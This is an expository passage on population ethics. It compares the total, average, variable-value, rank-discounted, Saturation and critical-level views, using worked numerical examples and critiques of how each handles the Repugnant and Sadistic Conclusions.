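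The conclusion is about which outcome is better, and it does not imply that we should aim for a crowded, drab world. Huemer points out that crowding eventually lowers welfare so much that the total falls. In the earlier example of a society that becomes crowded, the total peaks at 360 but is only 11.9 with 119 people, who each live at 0.1. This answers the worry that adopting the total view as a policy would lead to a drab world, but not the objection that such a world would be worse even if it had the larger total.

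### The mere addition argument

Parfit showed that one can reach the Repugnant Conclusion without assuming the total view. Teaching notes from Pomona College (2021) put numbers on the argument, with 1.0 as a very good life:

| Outcome | People and welfare | Sum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 at 1.0 | 100 | 1.0 |
| A+ | the same 100 at 1.0, and 100 more at 0.4 | 140 | 0.7 |
| B | 200 at 0.8 | 160 | 0.8 |

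1. A+ is not worse than A. It differs only by 100 extra people whose lives are worth living and who affect nobody else.
2. B is better than A+. The population is the same size, the sum and the average are both higher, and everyone is equally well off.
3. So B is better than A.

Repeating the argument from B means adding 200 people at a welfare of 0.32, then bringing everyone to 0.64. Each round doubles the population and cuts welfare by a fifth. After 31 rounds there are about 215 billion people at roughly 0.001, and each round was supposed to be an improvement.

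The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that step 3 assumes full comparability. If the ranking is incomplete, A+ might be neither better than, worse than, nor equally as good as A, and then it follows only that B is not worse than A.

Huemer makes the original people slightly better off when the newcomers arrive. He starts with a million people at welfare level 100, then raises them to 101 and adds 99 million people at 1. This is better for everyone who already existed, so even someone who gives no weight to the newcomers' welfare has a reason to call it an improvement. He then puts all 100 million people at 3, which raises total welfare from 200 million to 300 million and removes the inequality. Anyone who denies that this final population is better than the first has to reject the addition, the levelling or transitivity. Tännsjö's *Why Derek Parfit Had Reasons to Accept the Repugnant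 Conclusion* makes the levelling harder to reject by splitting it into many small transfers, each of which gives the worse-off more than it takes from the better-off.

Parfit accepted the addition and rejected the levelling. In his version, N people at 200 live alongside a million times as many at 1, and the levelling puts everyone at 2. He thought this would make things worse, because art, science and deep friendship would disappear. He held that enough high-quality lives are better than any number of much less good lives, although each extra life of the less good kind adds some value.

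The difficulty for this view is that quality can fall gradually. Parfit replies that many outcomes are only "imprecisely" equal. For example, being a doctor might be neither better nor worse for you than being a fairly successful writer, and neither better nor worse than being a slightly more successful one, even though the second writing career is plainly better than the first. Because "not worse than" is not transitive in such cases, a series of steps can lead to a much worse outcome even if no single step is a change for the worse.

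Parfit tests this reply on a case with a small loss of quality. N people have welfare 101, a million times as many have 95, and the levelling puts everyone at 99. He has to deny that this is an improvement, although a million people gain 4 units for every one who loses 2. He admits that this denial is not plausible in itself, but argues that it is less implausible than the Repugnant Conclusion. His case therefore depends on whether the intuition against the Repugnant Conclusion is strong enough to justify the denial.

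### How far to trust the intuition

Huemer thinks the intuition that the Repugnant Conclusion is false deserves very little weight, for several reasons. When we compare a small population of very good lives with a huge population of lives barely worth living, we may be asking which we would rather belong to, and that ignores how many people there are. We also cannot picture a billion people any more vividly than a million. And we are bad at compounding small quantities. Huemer cites a study in which people were more willing to wear seatbelts when told the risk of injury over a lifetime than when told the risk per trip.

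Parfit replies that we can understand the belief that no number would be enough without picturing a number. He is right that we can understand it, but Huemer's objection is about where the belief comes from. People who underrate large numbers would probably hold it whether or not it was true.

We may also imagine lives barely worth living as worse than they are. Parfit's early description of such a life, with nothing good in it but muzak and potatoes, strongly influenced how people picture one. *Population Ethics* reports the argument that a life like that would not be worth living at all, whereas someone whose life is above zero has reason to be glad of it. Huemer adds that when we weigh the goods and bads in a realistic life, we could easily mistake a life at −1 for one at 2. Jesper Ryberg and Tännsjö suggest that even privileged people in rich societies typically have lives only barely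 worth living. If so, people in the vast population would live about as well as those privileged people do. But an ordinary run of bad luck would then push such a life below zero, which many people find hard to believe.

By 2016 Parfit agreed that muzak and potatoes was too simple a picture. People like us might compose long poems in such conditions, or might find them worse than nothing. He proposed imagining much simpler beings instead, with slight pleasures like those of lizards basking in the sun. The total view still implies that enough of these animals would be better than many humans living the best possible human lives. This version largely escapes the charge that we picture the lives as too bleak, since people are unlikely to mistake a basking lizard for a suffering one, but the worry about large numbers still applies.

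Defenders can also cite *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology* (Budolfson and Spears, 2022), which argues that many rival rules lead to the Repugnant Conclusion too once we count people whom the choice does not affect. Together, these replies make the Repugnant Conclusion a weak reason to abandon the total view, at least for anyone who accepts both steps of Huemer's version.

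### Outweighing extreme suffering

The Very Repugnant Conclusion is harder to defend. It is the claim that for any population of excellent lives, a population containing any number of terrible lives would be better, provided that it also contained enough lives barely worth living. The earlier population of a million people at 100 has the same total welfare as a population with a million people at −100 and two billion at 0.1, because −100 million plus 200 million is 100 million. With any more people at 0.1, the total view ranks the second population as better. This calculation requires no assumption about risk. Arrhenius (2003), in *The very repugnant conclusion*, argues that this conclusion is more repugnant than Parfit's original.

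The Center for Reducing Suffering describes a variant in which the barely good lives contain unbearable suffering, counterbalanced by slightly more bliss. The total view treats such a life as interchangeable with a calm one at the same welfare level, because it adds up only the overall welfare of each life.

Huemer's doubts about intuition help less here, because even if we underrate the two billion mild lives, that would not explain why the million terrible ones seem so important. A better reply is that everyone who thinks humanity should continue must accept some trade of this kind. As Huemer observes, unhappy people make up more than a millionth of each generation, so unless happy lives can compensate for unhappy ones, it is bad for the species to go on. But someone can accept that trade and still deny that very slight benefits could ever make up for torture, however many people receive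 them.

Giving extra weight to suffering does not remove the problem. If each unit below zero counts ten times, the terrible lives contribute −1 billion, and matching the excellent population takes 11 billion people at 0.1 instead of two billion. With any finite weight, some number of people at 0.1 is enough. Someone who finds every such number unacceptable has to give up the idea that small benefits always add up, and therefore the total view.

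### Tiny chances of enormous populations

On its own, the total view ranks outcomes, not gambles. If we add that a gamble is as good as its expected total welfare, small probabilities of enormous populations can dominate the ranking. In *The Saturation View*, MacAskill (2026) calls the result Extreme Fanaticism: however good a guaranteed outcome is, a gamble that will almost certainly turn out terribly is better if it carries a tiny chance of a good enough outcome.

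For example, suppose we must choose between guaranteeing 10 billion people lives at welfare level 80 and taking a gamble. The gamble almost certainly gives 10 billion people lives at −80, but has a one in ten million chance of producing a much larger population at 80. The gamble has the higher expected total once that larger population exceeds about 200 quadrillion. By the Repugnant Conclusion, the larger population could instead have lives at 0.1, if it were 800 times as large.

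MacAskill points out that this result requires the axioms of expected utility theory, or certain weaker versions of them, together with a separability principle for gambles. A defender of the total view can reject one of these. In the formula from the economists' theorem, society maximises the expected value of φ applied to the total. If φ rises towards a ceiling, sure outcomes keep the same order, but no prize is large enough to justify every gamble. However, whether to accept a bet can then depend on how much welfare there is in distant places that the bet does not affect, and avoiding that sort of dependence was one of the attractions of adding. A defender can also ignore very small probabilities, which MacAskill finds very unsatisfying.

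Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, suspects that the answer lies in limits on what morality can demand. It might be better to take the gamble but still permissible to decline. People would then not have to risk everything on remote possibilities. The gamble would still rank higher, however, so anyone who simply wants the best prospects for the world would accept it.

### Infinite populations

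Some mainstream theories in cosmology suggest that space is infinite and contains infinitely many inhabited planets. The total view has trouble with such a universe even if we know for certain what each option would produce. Infinitely many people at welfare level 2 have the same infinite total as infinitely many people at level 1, although the first population seems clearly better off. If infinitely many people are at 2 and infinitely many others are at −1, there is no total. Adding a happy person to an infinite population of happy people does not change the total, so the view no longer counts the addition as an improvement. Expected totals run into the same trouble if there is even a small probability that the universe is infinite.

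Infinite populations also create a conflict between two principles that the sum satisfies in finite cases. Suppose there is one person for every whole number, positive, negative or zero. Everyone numbered 1 or higher has a good life, and everyone else has a poor one. If person 0 gets a good life too, somebody is better off and nobody is worse off, so by strong Pareto the change is an improvement. But giving each person's welfare to the person numbered one lower produces the same result, so if it makes no difference who has which life, the two worlds are equally good.

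*Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance* (2024) keeps Pareto but weakens the impartiality condition. A world no longer has to be exactly as good as its own rearrangement, but the ranking of two worlds must stay the same if we rearrange people in the same way in both.

Ord also keeps Pareto, and replaces ordinary infinite sums with hyperreal numbers, an extension of the real numbers that distinguishes infinite quantities of different sizes. If welfare is 1 in every period, the running totals are 1, 2, 3 and so on, which Ord represents with the infinite number ω. Welfare of 2 in every period gives 2ω, and a single period at 0 followed by 1 for ever gives ω − 1. A small change to one part of an infinite future therefore alters the total, but swapping any finite number of periods does not.

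The sign of some infinite sums depends on an arbitrary mathematical choice about which positions in the sequence count. For example, 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … has running totals of 1, −1, 2, −2 and so on, so it is positive if the odd positions count and negative if the even ones do. Ord accepts a ranking of two futures only if it holds on every such choice, which leaves some pairs unranked. The resulting ranking matches that of an older rule, the overtaking criterion, on which one future is better than another if its running total eventually moves ahead and stays ahead. Ord adds numerical values for the options, so that we can say how much better one is than another, or multiply an option's value by a probability.

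For a population spread through space, the method adds up welfare inside a sphere that grows from a starting point. Ord acknowledges that physical space is widely thought to have no privileged starting point, that relativity adds complications, and that he can't see how to apply the method to a bare set of people without locations. These problems are especially serious for the total view, since its defenders began from the idea that a life has the same value wherever it is lived. The theory also remains fanatical, because it ranks any real chance of an infinitely good outcome, however small, above every finite outcome.

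## The average view and rules that give extra lives diminishing value

A population made up of lives barely worth living has an average welfare barely above zero, however large it is. The average view therefore avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, which is the main reason to prefer it to the total view. It also fits the common thought that a country does well when its people live well, whether it has five million people or fifty million. A self-interested observer behind the veil of ignorance who was sure to exist would also choose the average view.

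### Adding bad lives

On the average view, a new life improves an outcome if its welfare is above the existing average and worsens the outcome if it is below. Whether the life is good or bad for the person living it does not matter by itself.

Future A, from the earlier example, has ten people at welfare 8. Adding one person at −1 lowers the average to 79/11, or about 7.18, while adding ten people at 3 lowers it to 5.5. So the average view ranks creating one person whose life is worse than nothing above creating ten people who would be glad to be alive. This is an instance of the Sadistic Conclusion, that adding a few people with bad lives can be better than adding more people with good ones. As Greaves explains, a large group with positive but below-average welfare can lower the average more than a small group with negative welfare.

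Some authors use the name "Sadistic Conclusion" for a stronger claim. In *The Axiomatic Approach to Population Ethics*, Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2001) say that a rule implies the Sadistic Conclusion only if, for every population of bad lives, some larger population of good lives is worse. The average view doesn't imply this, because good lives always have a positive average and bad lives a negative one. It can rank adding bad lives above adding good ones only when other people already exist.

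A defender might reply that both additions make future A worse, so the view recommends neither if we can leave A alone. This doesn't help when existing lives are bad. Suppose the only ten people who ever live are in torment at −10. Adding ten more at −8 raises the average to −9, so the average view counts the creation of ten more tormented people as an improvement, although it relieves nobody's suffering. The existing lives need not all be bad either. In an example from Blackorby and colleagues, one person has welfare 6 and another has −14, for an average of −4, and adding a third person at −2 counts as an improvement. It is hard to see what could justify these verdicts.​

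The view also ranks one person at 8.01 above ten billion people at 8. If it averaged over the people alive at one time instead of over whole lives across all of history, it would recommend painlessly killing anyone below the average, provided nobody else was affected. Blackorby and colleagues avoid this by counting lifetime welfare, so killing someone shortens their life but doesn't remove it from the calculation.

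Kalle Grill has proposed adding up the average welfare of each generation, partly so that the lives of people long dead would no longer affect whether a new life is an improvement. Tarsney, Geruso and Spears (2023), in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, argue that other irrelevant lives still affect the result, and that the proposal, unlike total or average welfare, can favour an outcome that is worse for everyone. Suppose Ann has welfare 10 and Bob has 2 in the first generation, and Cat has 2 in the second. The averages are 6 and 2, which add up to 8. Now suppose Bob's parents freeze the embryo and he is born a generation later, with Ann at 9 and Bob and Cat at 1 each. All three are worse off, but the averages are now 9 and 1, which add up to 10.

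### Making each extra life count for less

Thomas Hurka in 1983 and Yew-Kwang Ng in 1989 explored a compromise that behaves like the total view when there are few people and like the average view when there are many. These variable-value views have the form

value = average welfare × g(n)

where n is the number of people and g is a multiplier that rises with n, but ever more slowly, towards a ceiling. Setting g(n) = n would give back the total view.

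Take the multiplier

g(n) = 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹

The first person adds 1 to the weighted count, the second 0.9 and the third 0.81, so the count approaches 10 but never reaches it. The count is about 6.51 for the ten people in future A, 8.78 for the twenty in B and 9.58 for the thirty in C. Multiplying these counts by average welfare, which is 8 in A, 5.5 in B and 4 in C, gives values of 52.1, 48.3 and 38.3. The order is the same as on the average view, but the gap between A and B is much smaller.

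The difference from the average view is clearest in small populations. If everyone already lives at 8, the average view says that a newcomer must also live at 8 or more to avoid making things worse. With this multiplier, the minimum depends on how many people there are:

| People already at 8 | Lowest welfare at which a newcomer does not make things worse |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 3.5 |
| 20 | 5.7 |
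| 100 | 8.0 |

The ceiling on g blocks the Repugnant Conclusion, because people at 0.1 can never be worth more than 10 × 0.1 = 1 in total, however many there are. A less welcome result is that no number of people at 5 could be as good as the ten people in A, because their value always stays below 50. A more realistic multiplier would level off at billions or trillions of people, and the point at which it levels off matters a great deal.

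Variable-value views of this form share the average view's problem with bad lives. Adding one person at −1 to A gives a value of 49.3, while adding ten at 3 gives 48.3, so the Sadistic Conclusion still follows. Blackorby and colleagues also show that the welfare level above which adding someone counts as an improvement is always some fraction of the existing average, so it is negative when the average is negative. If ten people live at −8, adding an eleventh at −3 counts as an improvement. The only rule of this form without this defect is the total view, for which the fraction is zero.

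Theodore Sider showed in 1991 that a rule can avoid the Repugnant Conclusion without ever counting the addition of a good life as a change for the worse. His rule, Geometrism, ranks people with good lives from best off to worst off and gives each a smaller weight than the one before. It does the same for people with bad lives, starting with the worst off. Adding a good life then raises the weighted total, but that total has a ceiling. However, the rule favours the better off. Greaves gives the example of Jim at 100 and Bob at 20. With weights of 1 and 0.9, their weighted total is 118. If both were at 62, they would be equal and have more welfare in total, but their weighted total would be only 117.8. Sider did not believe the rule and offered it only to show that such a rule was possible.

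### Giving the worst off the most weight

Reversing Sider's order gives a much more attractive rule. Asheim and Zuber (2014), in *Escaping the repugnant conclusion*, line people up from worst off to best off and give each successive person less weight. If w₁ is the welfare of the worst-off person, w₂ that of the next, and so on, the value of the population is

β[u(w₁) − u(c)] + β²[u(w₂) − u(c)] + … + βⁿ[u(wₙ) − u(c)]

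Here β is a number between 0 and 1, u is an increasing function that can give extra priority to people with low welfare, and c is a critical-level parameter of zero or more. The rule, which they call rank-discounted utilitarianism, discounts welfare by a person's position in the line, so people don't count for less merely because they are born later.

In the simplest version, c is zero and u leaves welfare unchanged. If β is 0.9, we can divide every weight by 0.9 so that the first weight is 1. This doesn't affect the ranking, and it makes the results easy to compare with those of the previous rule.

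| Rule | A: 10 at 8 | B: 10 at 8, 10 at 3 | C: 30 at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 80 | 110 | 120 |
| Average | 8 | 5.5 | 4 |
| Variable-value | 52.1 | 48.3 | 38.3 |
| Rank-discounted | 52.1 | 37.7 | 38.3 |

The last two rules agree about A and C, where everyone is equally well off, but not about B. The ten people at 3 get the ten largest weights, so the ten people at 8 contribute much less than they do in A. B therefore ranks slightly below C, although its average is higher.

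Rank-discounting handles bad lives better than the average view does, because adding someone with a bad life never makes an outcome better, even if everyone else is worse off still. It also avoids what Asheim and Zuber call the Very Sadistic Conclusion, the stronger claim that Blackorby and colleagues test for. But it shares some of the average view's troubling comparisons. Adding one person at −1 to A leaves a value of 45.9, while adding ten people at 3 leaves 37.7. The ten newcomers have good lives, but they move everyone else to later places in the ranking, where welfare gets less weight.

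Rank-discounting is appealing partly because of how it handles choices between generations. Suppose that, starting from equality, the present generation could make a sacrifice to benefit every later generation by the same small amount. If we add up welfare, any sacrifice, however large, is justified when there are enough later generations. If we consider only the worst off, the sacrifice is never justified, because it would leave the present generation worst off. Rank-discounting allows a compromise because the combined weight of all later generations is limited but not zero.

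β determines where that compromise falls. As β approaches 1, the simple version approaches the total view, and as β approaches 0, the worst-off person's welfare decides almost everything. The effect of a given β also depends on the size of the population. When β is 0.9, the fifty worst-off people carry 99.5% of the weight in any large population, so the welfare of the other eight billion people alive today would barely affect the result. Applying the rule to human history therefore requires a β extremely close to 1.

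### Calibrating the rules to human history

In *What calibrating variable-value population ethics suggests*, Spears and Stefánsson (2024) calculate how close to the total view these rules must be to give a sensible answer in one realistic case. They borrow their method from the economist Matthew Rabin, who used small gambles to show what expected utility theory implies about large ones. For example, an expected-utility maximiser who always refuses an even chance of losing $100 or winning $105 must also refuse an even chance of losing $2,000 or winning any amount.

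Their starting assumption is that adding one more happy present-day professor to the whole of human history, without affecting anyone else, would not make it worse. They think this should hold even if the future turns out to be vast and splendid. They then imagine a history with these people in it:

| Group | Number of lives | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Past people | 120 billion | 1 |
| People with excellent lives by today's standards | 1 billion | 2 |
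| Future people | 1 trillion | 10 |

Average welfare is about 9, so adding a professor at 2 lowers it and is worse on the average view. The addition can be an improvement under a variable-value rule only if the rule's multiplier is still rising quickly at more than a trillion people. For a multiplier of the form 1 − e^(−n/α), Spears and Stefánsson find that α must be at least 2.35 trillion. For the rank-discounted rule, β must be at least 0.999999999999777.

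They then apply these settings to a case like Parfit's, asking how many people at 1% of the welfare of an excellent life would be better than 10 billion people with excellent lives. The total view requires more than 1 trillion, the calibrated variable-value rule about 1.30 trillion, and the rank-discounted rule about 1.13 trillion. Someone who rejected the total view because of what it implies here gains very little by switching to either rule.

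The two rules agree with the total view only up to a certain population size. To match 20 billion excellent lives, the total view requires 2 trillion people at 1%, and the calibrated variable-value rule requires about 4.4 trillion. Under the variable-value rule, no number of people at 1% can match more than roughly 24 billion excellent lives, because the multiplier has a ceiling. The limit for the rank-discounted rule is about 45 billion. Both rules therefore reject the Repugnant Conclusion for populations not much larger than Parfit's, and a defender could say that rejecting it matters most for populations of that size.

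The result also depends on assuming a trillion future lives. Geruso and Spears (2023) calculate that if the whole world settled at the current US fertility rate of 1.66 children per woman, there would be fewer than 30 billion future births. Calibrating with 30 billion future lives instead of a trillion lowers the minimum α to about 70 billion, and at that setting 10 billion excellent lives are better than any number of lives at 1%. Spears and Stefánsson can reply that they never predicted a trillion. A rule for ranking all possible populations must give acceptable answers about a vast future whether or not one happens, so it matters whether we would still welcome the professor if it did.

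A defender could also limit how much any one person's welfare can contribute. If a life at 10 counted for barely more than a life at 2, the professor would hardly lower the average, and the multiplier could level off much sooner. But then even an enormous gain to someone already very well off might add almost nothing. Spears and Stefánsson acknowledge that some people will accept that implication. They don't think a theory has to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, and suggest that it may be time to accept the conclusion.

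### The objection to uniform futures

All the rules so far depend only on how many people there are at each level of welfare. In a draft from April 2026, MacAskill sets out a theory he is developing with the philosopher Christian Tarsney. He thinks the earlier rules leave out something important. He compares two worlds of the same enormous size, Variety and Homogeneity, and finds Variety better. In Variety, everyone has a very good life and no two people are much alike. In Homogeneity, everyone is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety, with the same personality and the same experiences throughout life.

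Any rule that satisfies two common principles must rank Homogeneity above Variety. Raising everyone's welfare in Variety to that of the best-off person is an improvement by the Pareto principle, since some people gain and nobody loses. The result has exactly as many people at each welfare level as Homogeneity, so the two are equally good if it doesn't matter who has which life. This argument applies to the total view, the average view, and the variable-value and rank-discounted rules.

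Nobody has yet had to make such a choice, but MacAskill thinks digital minds could change that. If such minds can have welfare, a future civilisation could search for the design that produces the most welfare from a given amount of computing power and run it repeatedly. On most existing theories, the best possible future would then consist almost entirely of copies of that mind.

He offers several reasons to think that variety matters in itself. If most people could live for an extraordinarily long time, they would choose many different wonderful experiences over endless repetition of the best one, even if they would never get bored. The first *David* seems worth more than its thousandth replica. If a wonderful kind of experience never occurs because another kind is very slightly better, something of value seems to be missing from the world.

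Paolo Lammens, in a comment on MacAskill's summary, replies that we can't really imagine repetition without boredom, so we count the harm of repetition twice. The welfare figures already include whatever novelty is worth to the people living the lives. Forethought, MacAskill's research organisation, presented the theory in its newsletter, where other commenters doubt that the people in Homogeneity could be so well off, since they would never meet anyone different from themselves. Copying whole communities would avoid that problem, but a universe full of excellent Earths is also less disturbing than one full of copies of a single person. These replies weaken the intuition considerably, though they don't refute someone who still has it after setting boredom and loneliness aside.

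### The Saturation View

On MacAskill and Tarsney's theory, the value of an experience depends on its welfare and on how many similar experiences there are. The theory can be pictured as a map of all possible kinds of experience, with similar kinds close together. Each good experience adds value at its own place on the map and in a small area around it. The more value a place already has, the less another experience adds there, and no place can exceed a fixed limit. The value of a world is the total across the map for its good experiences minus the corresponding total for its bad ones.

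MacAskill gives a toy version with a three-by-three grid. The central cell holds lives with welfare very close to zero, and the eight outer cells hold different types of life with higher or lower welfare. A life in an outer cell spreads its welfare evenly over that cell and all the cells touching it, including diagonally. A life in the centre affects only the centre. A cell that receives x units of welfare is worth x/(x + 1), which approaches 1 as x grows.

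For example, suppose two people in one corner have welfare of 3 and 5, and someone in the next cell along the edge has 6. The first two spread 8 units over four cells, and the third spreads 6 units over six cells, including the same four. Four cells receive 3 units each and two receive 1 each, for a value of 4 × 0.75 + 2 × 0.5 = 4. A fourth person, in another corner, has a bad life, with welfare of −4. That life puts 1 unit of suffering on each of four cells, which subtracts 4 × 0.5 = 2, so the world is worth 2.

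A world where everyone has the same type of life lights up at most six cells, so it is worth less than 6 however many people it contains. With enough good lives of every type, a world's value approaches 9. Lives barely worth living light up only the central cell, so any number of them together are worth less than 1, which is how the theory blocks the Repugnant Conclusion. On this theory, adding such lives to a rich and varied world is acceptable, but then levelling everyone down to a life barely worth living would lose the variety.

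The ceiling also limits the value of a tiny chance of an enormous population. In the toy version, no outcome is worth more than 9, so a guaranteed value of 8 is better than any gamble that has less than an 8/9 chance of success and yields nothing otherwise. MacAskill expects the full theory's ceiling to be so high that ordinary populations are nowhere near it. Two copies of a blissful life would then be worth almost twice as much as one, and the theory would agree closely with the total view about most practical choices.

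The theory blocks the Repugnant Conclusion only by assuming that lives barely worth living can cover just a limited part of the map. Lammens calls this assumption ad hoc, since such lives might come in more varieties than excellent ones. MacAskill answers that some experiences, such as creative insight, have no barely pleasant form. He also says that we may draw the map to fit our considered moral judgements, including the judgement that the Repugnant Conclusion is false. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* objects to building a theory around the theorist's own intuitions in this way. If the map has no independent basis, the theory can show that rejecting the Repugnant Conclusion is consistent with valuing variety, but it can't give anyone a new reason to reject it.

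Even the answer about creative insight fails for lives that contain great joys and almost equally great suffering, since these can be as varied as we like and still be barely worth living overall. MacAskill prefers to apply the theory to experiences instead of whole lives. He accepts that enough of these up-and-down lives could be better than a population of excellent ones, and doesn't find that conclusion repugnant. Another drawback of applying the theory to whole lives is that it could favour helping people with unusual lives over worse-off people with ordinary ones.

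### Better for no one

The philosopher Elliott Thornley, in another comment on Forethought's newsletter, points out that moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes some people worse off and nobody better off, and asks what one could tell the people who lose. MacAskill replied in May 2026 that the value of variety lies in the pattern of the whole world, and that anyone who values art or nature for its own sake must also sometimes accept an outcome that is worse for people. He adds that someone who chooses a varied life makes some moments less good than they could have been, which is not objectionable if the life as a whole is better.

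This comparison works only if separate people are like moments in a single life. A person who gives up the best possible moment for a varied life gets to experience that variety, but each person in Variety lives only one of its many different lives.

*The Reified Referent*, a later critique, strengthens the objection with a case in which nobody is worse off in either world. Two beings live in sealed rooms and never learn of each other. In one world, the first has a foot massage and the second has a wonderful meal. In the other, both have the meal. Every experience is equally good, so neither being has any reason to prefer one world, but the Saturation View ranks the world with the massage higher. Some commenters on the post defend that ranking. One argues that if two experiences are exactly the same from the inside, there may be no fact about which of them one is having, so it is unclear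 that a second copy benefits anyone new. Another points out that adding up welfare is also a choice about how to combine lives, and nobody experiences the sum. Both replies have some merit, but the total view at least never ranks one world above another with the same people unless somebody is better off in it.

### Suffering that hardly counts

MacAskill considers the strongest argument against the theory to be about suffering. If the theory treats bad experiences the same way as good ones, additional suffering counts for less the more suffering of the same kind there already is. Suppose people in one edge cell of the toy grid already suffer so much that each of the six cells they affect has 999 units of suffering. Adding 1,000 units to each of these cells more than doubles the suffering but lowers the value of the world by only 0.003. Adding one new life at 0.005, the first good life in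 the central cell, raises the value by almost 0.005, so the two changes together count as an improvement.

Tobias Häberli, commenting on the same summary as Lammens, observes that torture is no less bad for its victim because others have already suffered similar torture. One response is to add up suffering without a ceiling and apply saturation only to happiness. But then a tiny chance of great enough suffering could outweigh a near-certainty of bliss, and enough lives just below zero could outweigh any amount of happiness. These are the kinds of result the theory was meant to avoid.

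MacAskill argues that any theory that limits how bad things can get and maximises expected value will face something similar. Suppose you think the universe is equally likely to be empty or to already contain a vast amount of suffering. You can arrange to create one barely good life if it is empty and a trillion suffering lives if it isn't. If the existing suffering is close enough to the limit, the trillion lives make things almost no worse, and the theory recommends the arrangement. He would set the limit astronomically high, so that such cases arise only when there are vast numbers of nearly identical sufferers.

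A high limit helps less if the universe is infinite. Every kind of experience might then already occur infinitely often, so the whole map would be as bright as it could be and nothing anyone did would make a difference. MacAskill accepts that we may live in such a universe. He leans towards measuring brightness with hyperreal numbers, as Ord does for infinite totals, so that another good experience would still add an infinitely small amount. Helping someone, or preventing someone's torture, would then be better than not doing so, but only by an infinitely small amount.

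## Critical levels and critical ranges

A rule can block the Repugnant Conclusion without making the value of a new life depend on how many other people there are. It only has to subtract a fixed amount, c, from each person's welfare before adding:

value = (w₁ − c) + (w₂ − c) + … + (wₙ − c)

The constant c is the critical level. Adding a life with welfare above c improves an outcome, adding one below c makes it worse, and adding one at exactly c leaves it equally good.

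| Critical level | A: 10 at 8 | B: 10 at 8, 10 at 3 | C: 30 at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the total view) | 80 | 110 | 120 |
| 2 | 60 | 70 | 60 |
| 5 | 30 | 10 | −30 |

Raising c lowers the value of larger populations more, because the formula subtracts c thirty times in C and only ten times in A. C ranks first if c is below 1, B if c is between 1 and 3, and A if c is above 3.

### Why economists favour the rule

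Blackorby and Donaldson proposed the rule in 1984, and Blackorby and colleagues defend it mainly because it is separable. Given their other basic assumptions, separability requires a constant critical level.

They illustrate the rule with a single parent whose disabled child will have a welfare level of 0 without extra help. The parent can spend money either on raising that to 5 or on having a second child, who would live at 6. The parent's own welfare is 6 either way. Total welfare is 11 if the money goes to the first child and 12 if it goes to a second, so the total view favours having another child, which many people find wrong. A critical level of c subtracts 2c from the first total and 3c from the second, so helping the existing child is better whenever c is above 1.

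A positive critical level also blocks the Repugnant Conclusion. If c is 2, a million people at welfare 100 have a value of 98 million. Each person at 0.1 has a value of −1.9, so adding more of them makes things worse. But people at 2.1 have a value of 0.1 each, so just over 980 million of them would be better than the million excellent lives. Greaves calls this the Weak Repugnant Conclusion. How bad this conclusion is depends on how good a life at the critical level is.

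### The cost of a positive level

With c at 2, adding one person at −1 lowers the value of an outcome by 3, and adding four people at 1 lowers it by 4. The rule therefore ranks adding the one bad life above adding the four good ones, which is the Sadistic Conclusion. The average view implies this too, but a positive critical level also implies the stronger version, which the average view avoids. A million people at −100 have a value of −102 million, and 103 million people at 1 have a value of −103 million, so the rule ranks the population of mildly good lives below the population in torment.

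Blackorby and colleagues accept this drawback. They point out that a million people at 1 would still be better than a million at −100. The population at 1 becomes the worse of the two only when we add lives that the rule already counts as undesirable additions. This explains the verdict, but anyone who finds the verdict absurd can treat it as evidence that those additions aren't undesirable.

Blackorby and colleagues also describe a restricted version of the rule that avoids the stronger conclusion. It uses the critical-level formula if average welfare is above c, the average view if it is between zero and c, and the total view if it is zero or lower. The restricted rule ranks every outcome in a higher band above every outcome in a lower one. They still prefer the original rule, because the restricted one is not separable. They add that the two rules agree about which outcome is best whenever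 some available outcome has an average above c, so we need not worry about the Sadistic Conclusion then.

That reassurance doesn't apply to the case of the single sufferer. Average welfare in future A is about 7.2 if we add her and 6 if we add the four people at 1 instead. Both averages are well above 2, so the restricted rule also uses the critical-level formula and ranks adding her as better.

### Choosing the level

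A low critical level c brings the rule close to the Repugnant Conclusion. Raising c makes the Sadistic Conclusion worse, because adding people with better lives then counts as making the outcome worse. Wanting to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion is a reason to make c positive, but it doesn't determine the value of c.

The philosopher John Broome gave two other reasons for a positive critical level in *Weighing Lives* (2004), and Bykvist disputes both in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ethically Neutral* (2007). Broome suggests that a life at zero throughout may be as bad as a life spent in a coma, and that it would be better if such a life never started. Bykvist replies that a life at zero is, by definition, not bad for the person living it. If it is bad because it is meaningless, the meaninglessness either lowers the person's welfare, which puts the life below zero, or matters apart from welfare,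 which Broome's theory does not allow.

Broome's second reason is the value of long lives. Suppose one person could live through four periods, or two people could live through two periods each, with a welfare of 1 in every period. The values are 4 − c and 4 − 2c, so a positive c favours the single longer life. This seems to explain why a couple should prolong their child's life instead of having another baby. Bykvist thinks the intuition arises instead because the existing child would lose something and because parents have special duties to the children they already have.

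The critical level would also have to be very high to give the right answer. For example, if treatment would add 30 to the existing child's welfare and a new child would live at 80, treating the existing child is better only if c is above 50. But then any population of miserable lives would be better than some larger population of people at 49. Bykvist concludes that c should be the level at which a life is neutral for the person living it, which makes the view equivalent to the total view.

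The critical level c could instead depend on population size, perhaps starting at zero and rising once there are enough people. Blackorby and colleagues object that this gives moral significance to particular population sizes. It also makes the rule non-separable. No argument so far supports one positive value of c over all others.

### Leaving the level open

One response is to use a range of critical levels. On the critical-range views that Thornley (2023) describes in *Papers in Population Ethics*, one outcome is at least as good as another if its value is at least as high for every critical level c in the range. If each outcome has the higher value at some level in the range, neither is at least as good as the other.

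Suppose the range runs from 0 to 4, and we add one person at welfare 2 to future A. The value of the outcome rises from 80 to 82 if c is 0 but falls from 40 to 38 if c is 4, so the addition makes the outcome neither better nor worse.

If a critical range includes welfare levels 2 and 3, adding a person at either level is neither better nor worse than adding nobody (outcome A). It isn't equally good either. If both additions were exactly as good as A, they would be exactly as good as each other, but it is plainly better for the person to live at 3 than at 2.

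The range from 0 to 4 leaves our three futures unranked, because setting c to 0 ranks them C, B, A and setting c to 4 reverses that order. A range from 1.5 to 2.5 ranks B best and leaves only A and C unranked against each other. A wider range requires fewer arbitrary choices but ranks fewer pairs of futures.

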